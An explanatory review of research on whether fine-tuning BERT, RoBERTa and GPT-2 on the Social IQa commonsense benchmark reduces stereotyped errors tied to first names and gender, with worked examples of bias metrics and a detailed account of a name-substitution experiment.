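# Does better social commonsense reasoning reduce stereotyped errors? Evidence from fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

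## The task, the models and the ways of measuring bias

Social commonsense reasoning is the ability to work out what people want, feel and are likely to do in ordinary situations. Language models are programs that estimate how likely words are to appear in a text. Researchers test their social commonsense reasoning with multiple-choice questions about short everyday scenes. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on such questions, raises its accuracy. Language models also learn stereotypes from the text they train on, and some of their wrong answers may depend on the name, gender or race of the person in the scene. A stereotype-linked error is a wrong answer that a model gives more often because it fits a stereotype of the person's group.

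Fine-tuning may or may not reduce stereotyped errors along with other errors. A model that makes better use of the scene might rely less on associations with a name. But a model can also become more accurate by learning new word associations, which may include stereotypes. The most direct evidence comes from three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. It includes an experiment that tracked accuracy and bias over ten epochs, or full passes through the training questions.

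### Social IQa

Most of this work uses the dataset from *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019). It has 37,588 questions: 33,410 for training, 1,954 for choosing settings (the development set) and 2,224 for the final test. Each question is about a short context and has three possible answers, one of them correct.

The questions were based on ATOMIC, a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) about the causes and effects of roughly 24,000 short events. The events use placeholders for people, such as PersonX paying for something of PersonY's. Each entry links an event to one of nine kinds of inference. For this event, one entry might record that X is generous, and another that Y will want to see X again. Crowd workers turned these entries into questions. From an event in which PersonX spills something all over the floor, one worker wrote a sentence about Alex spilling food. Another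 expanded the sentence into a context, adjusted an automatically generated question and supplied two correct answers. In the finished item, Alex has spilled freshly prepared food and made a huge mess, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. The choices are "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess".

Wrong answers needed more care, because people who invent them tend to leave stylistic patterns that a model can exploit without understanding the scene. Sap and colleagues therefore collected them in two ways. Some workers wrote answers that resembled the correct one in topic and length but were subtly wrong. Others saw the same context with a different question and answered that one correctly. For example, a worker asked what Alex needed to do *before* the spill might write "get ready to eat", which fits that question but not the original one. The switched answers were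 close to the correct ones in emotional tone, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.1. Cohen's d is a common effect size, calculated as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and values under 0.2 usually count as small.

For each question, Sap and colleagues kept the two of four wrong candidates that the correct answer least implied. Three more workers then answered each item, another five checked the development and test items, and questions without a majority answer were removed. Some shortcuts remained. Given only the three answers, without the context or question, BERT-large still scored 45.5% on the development set, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

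### Fitting BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to three choices

BERT and RoBERTa initially train by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts each word from only the words before it. According to Chang, Liu and colleagues in *Go Beyond Plain Fine-Tuning*, RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but trains on much more text, about 160 gigabytes compared with 40 for GPT-2.

None of the three comes with a way of answering Social IQa questions, so researchers add one. They join the context, the question and a single answer into one sequence and include a special classifier token. In BERT and RoBERTa this token stands at the beginning. In GPT-2 it has to stand at the end, since only the last position has access to the whole sequence. The model converts the token into a list of numbers, h, and a small scoring layer turns h into one score:

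score = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁)

The weights W₁, W₂ and b₁ are new and start from random values. The model runs once for each answer, and a softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model's choice is the first answer. Training adjusts the scoring layer and the pre-trained model together to raise the correct answer's probability.

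The scoring method matters for bias in two ways. Before fine-tuning, the scoring layer is random, so a model's answers are close to guesses whatever it learned in pre-training. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores, so a name affects the answer only when it favours one choice over another. If changing Alice to James adds the same amount to all three scores, the probabilities stay the same.

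The scores below are now of historical interest. The BERT, human and chance figures come from Sap and colleagues, and the others come from Chang and colleagues.

| | Parameters (millions) | Development set (%) | Test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-2, medium | 345 | 66.2 | – |
| GPT-2, largest | 1,558 | 71.7 | – |
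| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 69.0 | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 78.0 | – |
| Humans | – | 86.9 | 84.4 |

RoBERTa-large beats a GPT-2 of almost the same size by about 12 points, and it seems to learn much of what the task requires before fine-tuning. A version that Chang and colleagues also trained to predict hidden words reached 72.3% with a tenth of the training questions, while BERT-large only began to level off after about 20,000 examples. Fine-tuning on Social IQa may therefore do rather different things in RoBERTa-large and BERT-large.

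These are also the best results from a search over training settings. Chang and colleagues tried 18 combinations, and RoBERTa-large scored between 32.9%, which is no better than chance, and 78.0%, with an average of 63.8%. A bias measurement from one fine-tuned copy of a model is subject to the same instability.

### Where accuracy stands now

Models no longer need Social IQa training to pass these scores. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the preferences of American users, without using any Social IQa questions. It scored 80.23% on the test set, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 79.72%.

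Comparing such figures across years is risky because the format of the test has changed. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, compared two ways of testing large models without fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B scored 51.2% on Social IQa when it rated each answer in isolation and 72.9% when it was shown all three together. A fine-tuned model gains much less from seeing the alternatives. Chang and colleagues measured an improvement from 78.0% to 78.9% for RoBERTa-large.

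The human score is also uncertain. Sap and colleagues obtained 84.4% by asking three new workers about each of 900 test questions. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), participants matched the official answer in only 68% of a small sample of 180 trials, well below 84.4%. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) gives examples of Social IQa items whose official answer differs from the one people rate as most plausible. Some of a model's "errors" are therefore reasonable answers, and a gap of a few points between a model and the human score probably means little.

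Researchers have moved to harder questions to distinguish between the strongest models. *ZenGen* (ZenGen Team, 2026) tested 20 models on new social reasoning questions, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, got 72.08% right. The 20 models averaged 94.47% on the questions with a single correct choice, the format closest to Social IQa.

### Why the name should not matter

Someone who spills food on the floor will probably want to mop it up, whether the person is called Alice or James. A model needs the name to keep track of who did what, but the answer doesn't otherwise depend on it. In another Social IQa item, Alex beats the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, and the question is how Alex would feel. BERT-large wrongly chose an answer that suits Aubrey. Sap and colleagues took errors of this kind as a sign that models may be learning associations between words instead of reasoning about the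 situation.

In a name-substitution test, the researcher changes the name wherever it occurs in a question, adjusts the pronouns to match, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the model's choice changes. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes tests of this type as counterfactual, since they show what the model would have done had the person's identity been different. A model's agreement is how often it gives the same answer as the name varies. Doubtful official answers affect agreement less than accuracy, because a wrong label is wrong whether the question names Alice or James.

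If a model changes its answer when Alice is replaced with James, that alone is weak evidence of gender bias. The names also differ in how often they appear in training text, which famous people have them and sometimes how the model splits them into tokens. Any of these differences can change the answer when two choices have nearly equal scores. A convincing test uses many names for each group and measures whether answers differ more between the groups than within them.

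A name is only a proxy for identity. It can suggest a probable gender, ethnicity, generation or country of origin, because the people who have it are unevenly spread across those groups, but it cannot establish any of these for a particular person. A name more common among Black Americans may also suggest an age or an income, so a gap between two lists of names does not measure the effect of race alone. Names give almost no information about disability or sexual orientation. A model that treats Alice and James alike might still respond differently to an explicit phrase such as "a Black woman". Most names in the published Social IQa examples, including Alex, Jordan, Robin and Sydney, are used by both men and women, so substituting Alice or James may give a model a stronger cue to gender than many of its training questions did.

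### Two families of bias measure

One way to measure bias is to check which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) has 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion. A typical item has a sentence saying girls are more ___ than boys and offers "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated) for the blank. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model rates the stereotype as more probable than the anti-stereotype, averaged over the groups and professions in the test, and its ideal value is 50. A separate language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model rates a meaningful option as more probable than the unrelated one, and its ideal value is 100.

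A model that chooses at random also gets a stereotype score of 50, so a poor language model can look unbiased. Nadeem and colleagues therefore combine the two scores. They multiply the language modelling score by the smaller of the stereotype score and 100 minus the stereotype score, then divide by 50. A model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. The random model gets 50, and a perfect model gets 100.

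CrowS-Pairs is a crowdsourced collection of paired sentences that differ in the group they mention. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with two sentences that call a man aggressive, one about a Black man and one about a White man. A model shows bias on this measure if it regularly assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version.

The other family of measures is based on the errors a model makes on a task. For Social IQa, a researcher can ask the same questions with women's names and with men's names and compare the error rates. If a model gets 30% wrong with one set and 27% with the other, the gap is three percentage points. An effect size expresses this gap relative to how much the results vary from name to name. The researcher can also check which wrong answers the model chose, because a gap in error rates alone does not show that a stereotype caused it.

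Nadeem and colleagues object to task-based measures because they mix bias from pre-training with bias from the task data. The objection is fair if the aim is to grade a pre-trained model. It is weaker if the aim is to find out what fine-tuning changes, provided the same model is measured at several points during fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on Social IQa scores answers and no longer uses the layer that predicts words, so the sentence preferences that StereoSet measures may be a poor guide to the mistakes the model makes on social questions.

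### Spearman correlation

Spearman correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, so researchers can use it to test whether bias falls as accuracy rises. It compares ranks and ignores the size of the changes. It runs from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when both always rise together. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used it to compare how 23 models rank on the original Social IQa and on a filtered version with about 1,300 of the roughly 2,000 development questions, and found that the models largely keep their order.

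Suppose that a researcher saves five copies of a model during fine-tuning, known as checkpoints, and measures each one. These numbers are invented:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy (%) | Bias effect size | Accuracy rank | Bias rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.40 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 58 | 0.42 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 61 | 0.31 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 66 | 0.28 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

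The squared differences add up to 36. With n checkpoints and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)). Here that gives 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, which means bias tends to fall as accuracy rises.

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the two sets of ranks were unrelated. Five bias ranks can be ordered in 120 ways, and 16 of these give a correlation of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. A correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 therefore has a p-value of 16/120, or about 0.13, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05 even though the correlation is strong. With five points, only a perfect correlation of 1 or −1 would meet that threshold.

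The calculation also assumes that every order was equally likely to begin with. That assumption is doubtful for checkpoints from a single training run, because each one continues from the last. Accuracy usually climbs during training, and anything else that rises or falls steadily over the same period will correlate with it, even if the two are unconnected.

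## What higher accuracy does and does not imply about bias

As a model makes fewer errors, the largest possible difference in error rates between groups shrinks. This maximum can be calculated, and at the accuracy of BERT or RoBERTa it is still large.

### The limit on the gap

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same questions twice, once with women's names and once with men's. The two groups are then equally common. Call the higher error rate a, the lower one b and the overall error rate e:

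e = (a + b) / 2

Rearranging gives a − b = 2e − 2b. Since b cannot be negative, the gap a − b is at most 2e, which it reaches when the model makes all its errors on one group (b = 0). If e is above one half, a gap of 2e would require a to exceed 100%, so the limit becomes 2(1 − e). *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) calculates the same limit for a population that is half rich and half poor. The largest possible gap in vaccination rates, for example, is zero when no one or everyone is vaccinated, and rises linearly to 100 percentage points when half the population is vaccinated.

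BERT-base scored about 63% on Social IQa, an error rate of 37%, so the gap between the two groups' error rates could be as large as 74 points, with 74% errors for one group and none for the other. At 84% accuracy, close to the human score, the gap could be 32 points. It is certain to be 5 points or less only when accuracy is at least 97.5%. Early in fine-tuning, the maximum possible gap grows as accuracy improves. It is about 67 points for a model that guesses among three answers, compared with 74 points at BERT-base's final accuracy.

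The share of questions that a model answers differently for Alice and for James is also at most a + b, or 2e, because at least one of two different answers must be wrong. The gap can be much smaller than this share. For example, a model that gets ten questions wrong only for Alice and ten others wrong only for James has no gap, even though changing the name changes its answer to 20 questions.

Overall accuracy guarantees even less about a group that appears in few of the questions. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, writes the overall error rate, e, as an average of the groups' error rates weighted by group size. If a group accounts for a share p of the questions and the model makes no errors on the rest, the group's error rate is e/p. A model with 95% accuracy could therefore get half the questions wrong for a group that appears in 10% of them.

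Actual gaps may be well below the limit. Houweling and colleagues compared 43 countries, including Malawi and Peru. Skilled attendants were present at about 55% of births in both, but the gap between richer and poorer women was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru, so the overall rate was a poor guide to the gap.

### Absolute gap, relative gap and share of errors

Researchers can describe bias in errors with three quantities, which do not always rise and fall together. If a and b are the error rates for two groups, the absolute gap is a − b, in percentage points. The relative gap is (a − b)/b, which is the absolute gap as a proportion of the second group's error rate. The stereotyped share is the percentage of all errors that fit a stereotype.

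Suppose a model's error rate falls from 50% to 40% for one group and from 40% to 32% for another. The absolute gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, but the relative gap stays at 25% (10/40 before, 8/32 after).

The relative gap stayed the same because both error rates fell by a fifth. If the lower rate falls by a larger percentage than the higher one, the relative gap widens even though both groups are better off. According to *Measuring health disparities*, this happened with infant mortality in the United States between 2008 and 2009. The rates for Black and White infants both fell and the absolute gap narrowed, but the relative gap grew.

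Relative gaps become unstable when errors are rare. Than points out that a one-point gap is trivial in relative terms when the error rates are 51% and 50%, but when they are 2% and 1%, one rate is double the other. On 200 questions, rates of 2% and 1% correspond to four errors and two, a difference that could easily be chance. Than therefore replaces the error rate in the denominator with a chosen threshold whenever the rate is below that threshold.

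The relative gap also depends on whether the researcher counts errors or correct answers. In the first hypothetical example, accuracy rises from 50% to 60% for one group and from 60% to 68% for the other. The relative gap in accuracy falls from 20% to about 13%, while the relative gap in errors stays the same. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023), which reports the main fine-tuning experiment on Social IQa, defines its accuracy effect size as a relative gap in errors. This effect size can therefore stay flat while the absolute gap shrinks.

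In a second hypothetical example, one model makes 400 errors, 17% of them stereotyped, and another makes 100, 41% of them stereotyped. The second model's stereotyped share is more than twice as high, but it makes 41 stereotyped errors to the first model's 68, about two fifths fewer. It would make more only if its share exceeded 68%. The totals are invented, but the percentages come from *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022), which found that larger models made fewer errors but that a larger share of those errors were stereotyped.

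A stereotyped share means little without a baseline. If one of two wrong answers fits a stereotype, a model that picks between them at random will choose it half the time, so a share of 50% is no evidence of bias. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, built this baseline into the score for their benchmark of 58,492 questions about pairs of people, such as a girl and a boy in a maths class. In the ambiguous version of a question, the text does not reveal who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks either child makes an error. The bias score is

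error rate × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

The bias score equals the stereotyped errors minus the opposite errors, as a percentage of all answers. If a model's error rate falls from 40% to 20% while the stereotyped share of its errors rises from 60% to 75%, stereotyped errors fall from 24 to 15 per hundred questions. But the bias score rises from 8% to 10%, because the opposite errors fall by more, from 16 to 5.

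### The case for expecting improvement

A model is most likely to rely on a stereotype when it cannot infer the answer from the text. In the Social IQa question about arm wrestling, a model that tracks who won does not need to infer Alex's feelings from the names. If fine-tuning teaches models to use the events described, they should rely on stereotypes less often.

In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse, whether models stereotype more when the text is harder to understand. They added mistakes typical of English learners to WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a model must decide which of two workers a pronoun refers to. The right answer fits a gender stereotype about the occupation in some sentences and conflicts with one in others. The error rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures for two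 sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model and text | Errors when the stereotype fits (%) | Errors when it conflicts (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, clean text | 9.3 | 29.3 | 20.0 | 215 |
| 32 billion parameters, clean text | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 203 |
| 32 billion parameters, mistakes in about 30% of words | 9.1 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 134 |

This level of mistakes in the text widened the absolute gap in all five models that Marcuzzi and colleagues tested. They conclude that models fall back on stereotypes when they understand less. But the relative gap narrowed in all five, because the models' errors on the easier sentences grew by a larger proportion. On clean text, the larger Qwen model's absolute gap was a third of the smaller one's, but its relative gap was nearly the same. The results support the claim that higher accuracy reduces bias if bias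 means the absolute gap, but give it little support if bias means the relative gap.

A follow-up experiment is more persuasive because it changed the model's training. Marcuzzi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general commonsense questions containing learner mistakes, after removing questions with explicitly gendered words or WinoBias occupations. After this training, mistakes in the text no longer increased the model's bias on BBQ and increased it less on WinoBias. Fine-tuning on clean versions of the same questions did not produce this benefit on BBQ.

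Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, tested the hypothesis with general reasoning training, fine-tuning three models on worked reasoning about reading-comprehension questions, with no fairness data. On BBQ questions about age, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 78% to 93% when the text contained the answer and from 16% to 76% when it did not. They measured fairness by accuracy, which does not separate stereotyped errors from others. Even so, errors on the age questions whose text lacked the answer fell from 84% to 24%, so the number of stereotyped errors must also have fallen unless they made up under 29% of the original errors. The training data also included unanswerable questions, though, so the models may partly have learned to decline to answer.

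### The case against

Fine-tuning probably first removes the errors that the text makes easy to correct. This leaves errors on questions where the text gives little help or a stereotype strongly favors a wrong answer, so stereotypes may cause a larger share of the remaining errors. Fine-tuning can also teach new associations if certain names and answers often occur together in the training questions.

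Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* that models trained to reason step by step gain accuracy without becoming less biased. Their evidence for this is less clear than they suggest. On ambiguous BBQ questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 18%, compared with 10% for a version trained on reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1. About 44% of the original model's errors were stereotyped, compared with 49% for the reasoning-trained version. Stereotyped errors therefore fell from about 8 to 5 per hundred questions, and in neither model did they make up more than the 50% of errors expected from random choices.

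*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) has a clearer counterexample, in which accuracy and bias rose together. On questions where the text contained the answer, the reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than the original (90.5% against 87.7%) but had a higher bias score (7.5% against 5.4%). In two similar comparisons of Qwen models, accuracy rose and bias fell.

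### What each hypothesis predicts

To make the predictions precise, suppose that a language model always answers correctly when it can work out the answer from the text. When it cannot, it either follows a stereotype or guesses among three answers. Reliance is how often it follows the stereotype in these cases. The stereotype points to the right answer on half the questions and to a wrong answer on the other half.

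| | Answer not worked out (%) | Reliance (%) | Errors when the stereotype is right (%) | Errors when it is wrong (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap (%) | Stereotyped share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 32 | 44 | 12 | 38 | 37 |
| After, less reliance | 30 | 10 | 18 | 21 | 3 | 17 | 31 |
| After, same reliance | 30 | 20 | 16 | 22 | 6 | 38 | 37 |
| After, more reliance | 30 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 150 | 57 |

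Accuracy rises from 62% to between 80% and 83%, whether reliance on stereotypes increases or decreases. With no such reliance, 25% of errors would be stereotyped, because only half the questions have a stereotyped wrong answer.

The hypothesis of improvement predicts that reliance falls or stays the same. The absolute gap then falls at least in proportion to the errors, while the relative gap and the stereotyped share hold steady or fall. The opposing hypothesis predicts that reliance, the relative gap and the stereotyped share all rise. The absolute gap can still fall. For example, if reliance rose only to 30%, the absolute gap would drop from 12 points to 9, while the relative gap would grow to 64%. Because a smaller absolute gap is consistent with both hypotheses, telling them apart requires the relative gap or the stereotyped share.

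The table compares questions where a stereotype favours the right answer with questions where it favours a wrong one. Comparing the averages for women's and men's names can miss stereotyped errors, because errors about women in some scenes can cancel out errors about men in others.

### Which quantity matters for which harm

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "capability fairness" for a model working equally well, or justifiably differently, across groups. The absolute gap in error rates matters most for capability fairness because it shows how many extra mistakes the model makes. If an assistant misreads messages about one group 8 percentage points more often than messages about another, it makes 80 extra mistakes per thousand messages about that group, whatever the relative gap.

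Allocational harm, the unfair distribution of resources, opportunities or services, is often assessed with relative comparisons. Than cites the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requires the ratio of two groups' selection rates to be at least 0.8. Because the rule compares only selection rates, it can miss large relative differences in rejection rates. An employer that selects 90% of one group and 95% of another passes, yet rejects the first group twice as often. Social IQa answers don't determine who gets a job or a loan, so a relative gap on that dataset is only indirect evidence of allocational harm.

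Representational harm includes portraying people in a stereotypical way because of their identity, so it depends on which wrong answer the model chooses. Parrish and colleagues distinguish between attributing a stereotype to a particular person and reinforcing the stereotype in general. Each stereotyped error attributes a stereotype to someone, so 41 such errors are better than 68. Reinforcement also depends on the share of errors that are stereotyped, because a user who sees mostly stereotyped mistakes may take the pattern for a fact about the group.

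## An experiment on first names before and after fine-tuning

Jeoung and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa on Social IQa and tested how much each model's answers depended on the name in the question, before fine-tuning and after ten epochs. Earlier research on names had mostly examined pre-trained models, but models in use have often been fine-tuned for their task. After fine-tuning, all three models got about as many questions wrong with common names as with rare ones. Their answers still varied more among rare names than among common ones. Error rates and agreement between answers did not differ significantly between men's and women's names, before or after fine-tuning.

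### Templates and names

Jeoung and colleagues turned Social IQa questions into templates with placeholders for the person's name and pronouns. In one template, someone goes to the doctor for a routine checkup and learns that they need rest. The question is what this person will want to do next, and the choices are to call the doctor, to finish all their projects and postpone the rest, or to take time off from work. Taking time off is the correct answer, whatever the person's name or pronouns.

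A coreference program, which matches pronouns to the people they refer to, found the words to replace. It scores about 80 out of 100 on a standard test, so it probably missed some. In one published example, a question about a party, a wrong answer includes "party boy" for James and Robert but "party girl" for Navajo and Windfield, although all four have male pronouns. If the test data contained many such mismatches, some of the difference between common and rare names came from the wording of the answers.

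Jeoung and colleagues took the 200 most frequent names, such as Mary and James, and the 200 least frequent, such as Andrine and Leuvenia, from a file of US baby names covering 139 years. They describe the file as census data, but the Social Security Administration publishes it. According to the agency's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, the file leaves out names with fewer than five occurrences to protect privacy. Many names probably tie at or near this minimum, which would make the choice of the 200 least frequent partly arbitrary.

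Birth records are also an imperfect guide to how often a word appears in a model's training data. Navajo is rare as a first name but common in text as the name of a people and a language, so a model may treat it differently from other rare names.

To compare names by gender, Jeoung and colleagues used the gender in the birth records. They counted a name recorded for both, such as Lee, as both male and female. This reflects real use but makes the two lists more alike, so any difference between them is harder to detect.

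Jeoung and colleagues added a new scoring layer to each model and trained the models on the dataset's original training questions. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's weights, was 0.00001. They saved a checkpoint after every epoch.

### Direct and indirect effects

A name can influence a model's answer directly or through the pronouns that come with it, such as "she" with Mary. Jeoung and colleagues drew both paths in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects.

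To measure the direct effect, they kept the template the same, filled it with names from two lists and compared the average results:

direct effect = sum over templates of (average for list 1 − average for list 2)

The p-values come from a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers kept the template and the name the same and changed only the pronouns. For example, they might compare a question about Pat that uses "he" with the same question using "she".

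The separation works well for comparing frequent and rare names of the same gender, because the pronoun stays the same. It works less well for comparing men's names with women's. Replacing Mary with James also changes "she" to "he", so the "direct" effect of gender in the results seems to include the effect of the pronouns.

### How the effect sizes work

The first effect size, d_ACC, is the relative gap in error rates:

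d_ACC = (error rate for list 1 − error rate for list 2) / error rate for list 2

Although d_ACC has "accuracy" in its name, it counts wrong answers, so a positive value means more errors on the names in list 1. List 1 contains the frequent names in the comparison of frequent and rare names, and the men's names in the comparison by gender.

The second effect size, d_AGR, compares agreement in the same way. Suppose there are N names in a list, and the model picks the three answers for n₁, n₂ and n₃ of them:

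agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + n₃(n₃ − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

This is the probability that two different names, drawn at random from the list, get the same answer. As an invented example, suppose that a model's answers to one question split 180/15/5 for 200 rare names and 190/8/2 for 200 frequent names:

rare names: (180 × 179 + 15 × 14 + 5 × 4) / (200 × 199) = 32,450 / 39,800 ≈ 0.815

frequent names: (190 × 189 + 8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (200 × 199) = 35,968 / 39,800 ≈ 0.904

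The effect size is the difference divided by the agreement for rare names, or about 0.11. A positive d_AGR means that frequent names get more consistent answers. With 200 names and three possible answers, agreement cannot fall below about 0.33, although Jeoung and colleagues describe it as ranging from 0 to 1.

Agreement does not depend on which answer is correct, so two lists of names can differ in agreement and have the same number of errors. Suppose a model answers one question correctly for 190 of 200 frequent names and 180 of 200 rare ones. On a second question, it gives the same wrong answer for 190 frequent names and 180 rare ones, and the right answer for the others. The frequent names produce 10 + 190 = 200 errors and the rare names 20 + 180 = 200. The model departs from its usual answer more often for rare names on both questions, which adds 10 errors on the first and removes 10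 on the second.

### Errors

The table gives d_ACC before fine-tuning and after ten epochs. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Comparison | GPT-2, before | BERT, before | RoBERTa, before | GPT-2, after | BERT, after | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and rare names | −.070 | .258* | −.040 | .002 | .007 | .004 |
| Men's and women's names | .001 | .005 | −.025 | .002 | −.002 | .002 |
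| Frequent and rare men's names | −.059 | .275* | −.018 | −.004 | .006 | .011 |
| Frequent and rare women's names | −.089 | .241* | −.060 | .008 | .008 | −.002 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT's error rate was 25.8% higher for frequent names than for rare ones. If its error rate averaged 67%, the rate for random guessing, it would be wrong about 74% of the time for frequent names and 59% for rare ones. After fine-tuning, the difference was 0.7% and no longer significant (p = .841). That would be about a quarter of a percentage point at an error rate of 37%, which is typical for BERT-base on this dataset. None of the 12 differences after fine-tuning was significant, and the largest, 1.1%, would be less than half a percentage point at that error rate.

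The original gap may be an accident of the untrained scoring layer rather than a bias in BERT that fine-tuning removed. If BERT represents frequent and rare names slightly differently, the layer's random starting weights could turn that difference into a preference for one answer or another. Different random weights might have produced more errors on rare names instead. This explanation is an inference from how the models work, and Jeoung and colleagues did not test it.

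The direction of BERT's gap is also a reason to doubt it. Previous work suggested that models would do worse on rare names, but BERT did worse on frequent ones. GPT-2 and RoBERTa had small, non-significant differences in the opposite direction. Repeating the first measurement with several random scoring layers would show how much of BERT's gap was due to chance. The results after fine-tuning don't have this problem and are good evidence that name frequency had little effect on average accuracy.

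### Agreement

The same comparisons for d_AGR gave a different result:

| Comparison | GPT-2, before | BERT, before | RoBERTa, before | GPT-2, after | BERT, after | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and rare names | −.0004 | .058* | .048* | .013* | .022* | .012* |
| Men's and women's names | .020 | .009 | .010 | .004 | −.002 | .007 |
| Frequent and rare men's names | .003 | .068* | .060* | .017* | .027* | .015 |
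| Frequent and rare women's names | −.004 | .047* | .030* | .009 | .016 | .010* |

After fine-tuning, all three models gave more consistent answers for frequent names than for less frequent ones. Jeoung and colleagues emphasise that the effect persisted, but it also shrank, by about three fifths in BERT and three quarters in RoBERTa. In GPT-2, the effect was absent at first and appeared during fine-tuning.

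The remaining effects are small. In the worked example, 200 rare names split 180/15/5. If frequent names split 182/15/3, the effect size would be .022, the same as BERT's after fine-tuning. On a question like this one, that means two more names in 200 get the most common answer.

The evidence is strongest for BERT, with a p-value below .001, compared with .02 for both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The two tables contain 48 tests, and two or three of these would be expected to fall below .05 by chance, so a single value of .02 is not very convincing. But all nine comparisons of frequent and rare names after fine-tuning point in the same direction. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the comparisons are not independent because they share models and questions.

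The results split by gender do not establish that frequency matters more for men's or women's names. The effect was significant for men's names in GPT-2 and BERT and for women's names in RoBERTa. But RoBERTa's effect was larger for men's names (.015), where it narrowly missed significance (p = .052), than for women's names (.010). The tables give only one value for each model, so the variation between fine-tuning runs is unknown.

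Jeoung and colleagues suggest that models make more varied mistakes on rare names. The agreement score alone cannot show this, because it counts correct and incorrect answers together. Lower agreement could mean that the wrong answers are more varied, that the model switches between right and wrong answers more often, or both.

### Possible explanations

Jeoung and colleagues examined the fine-tuned GPT-2 to find out why rare names get less consistent answers. One reason is that tokenizers, the programs that divide text into units called tokens, usually keep common names whole and split rare ones. Mary is a single token, but Leuvenia is split into four (Le, u, ven and ia). The model has to combine these pieces, some of which also occur in unrelated words.

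They also recorded which neurons were active as GPT-2 processed each word. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to sort the activity into a few recurring patterns. In eight example sentences, the rare names activated different groups of neurons from the frequent names. Jeoung and colleagues say this does not explain why the answers vary. The examples also cannot separate the effect of a name's rarity from the effect of splitting it into pieces.

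Name splitting remains common in newer models. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) covers nearly half a million first names and the tokenizers of 12 large language models. Only 23,095 of the names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Differences between demographic groups remained after adjusting for name frequency and length.

A second possible explanation is how GPT-2 represents names. Each layer of the model represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that the surrounding text can change. Jeoung and colleagues compared the vectors for different names using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the last layer, the vectors for rare names were less similar to each other than those for frequent names. The differences were small, with all values at about 0.96 or above. Linear centered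 kernel alignment, another measure of similarity, showed the same trend.

Jeoung and colleagues interpret this as weaker contextualisation, meaning that the surrounding text has less effect on the vectors of rare names. They took the approach from Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, which instead compared each name's vectors across 1,000 contexts and found that a rare name's vector varied less from one context to the next. The two findings are compatible because, if context changes the vectors of rare names less, each name stays closer to its own starting point and different rare names remain further apart.

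*Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a coding error in the part of the earlier study that compared vectors between layers. After correction, that comparison showed no significant link with name frequency. The erratum does not affect the finding about contexts, which relied on cosine similarity.

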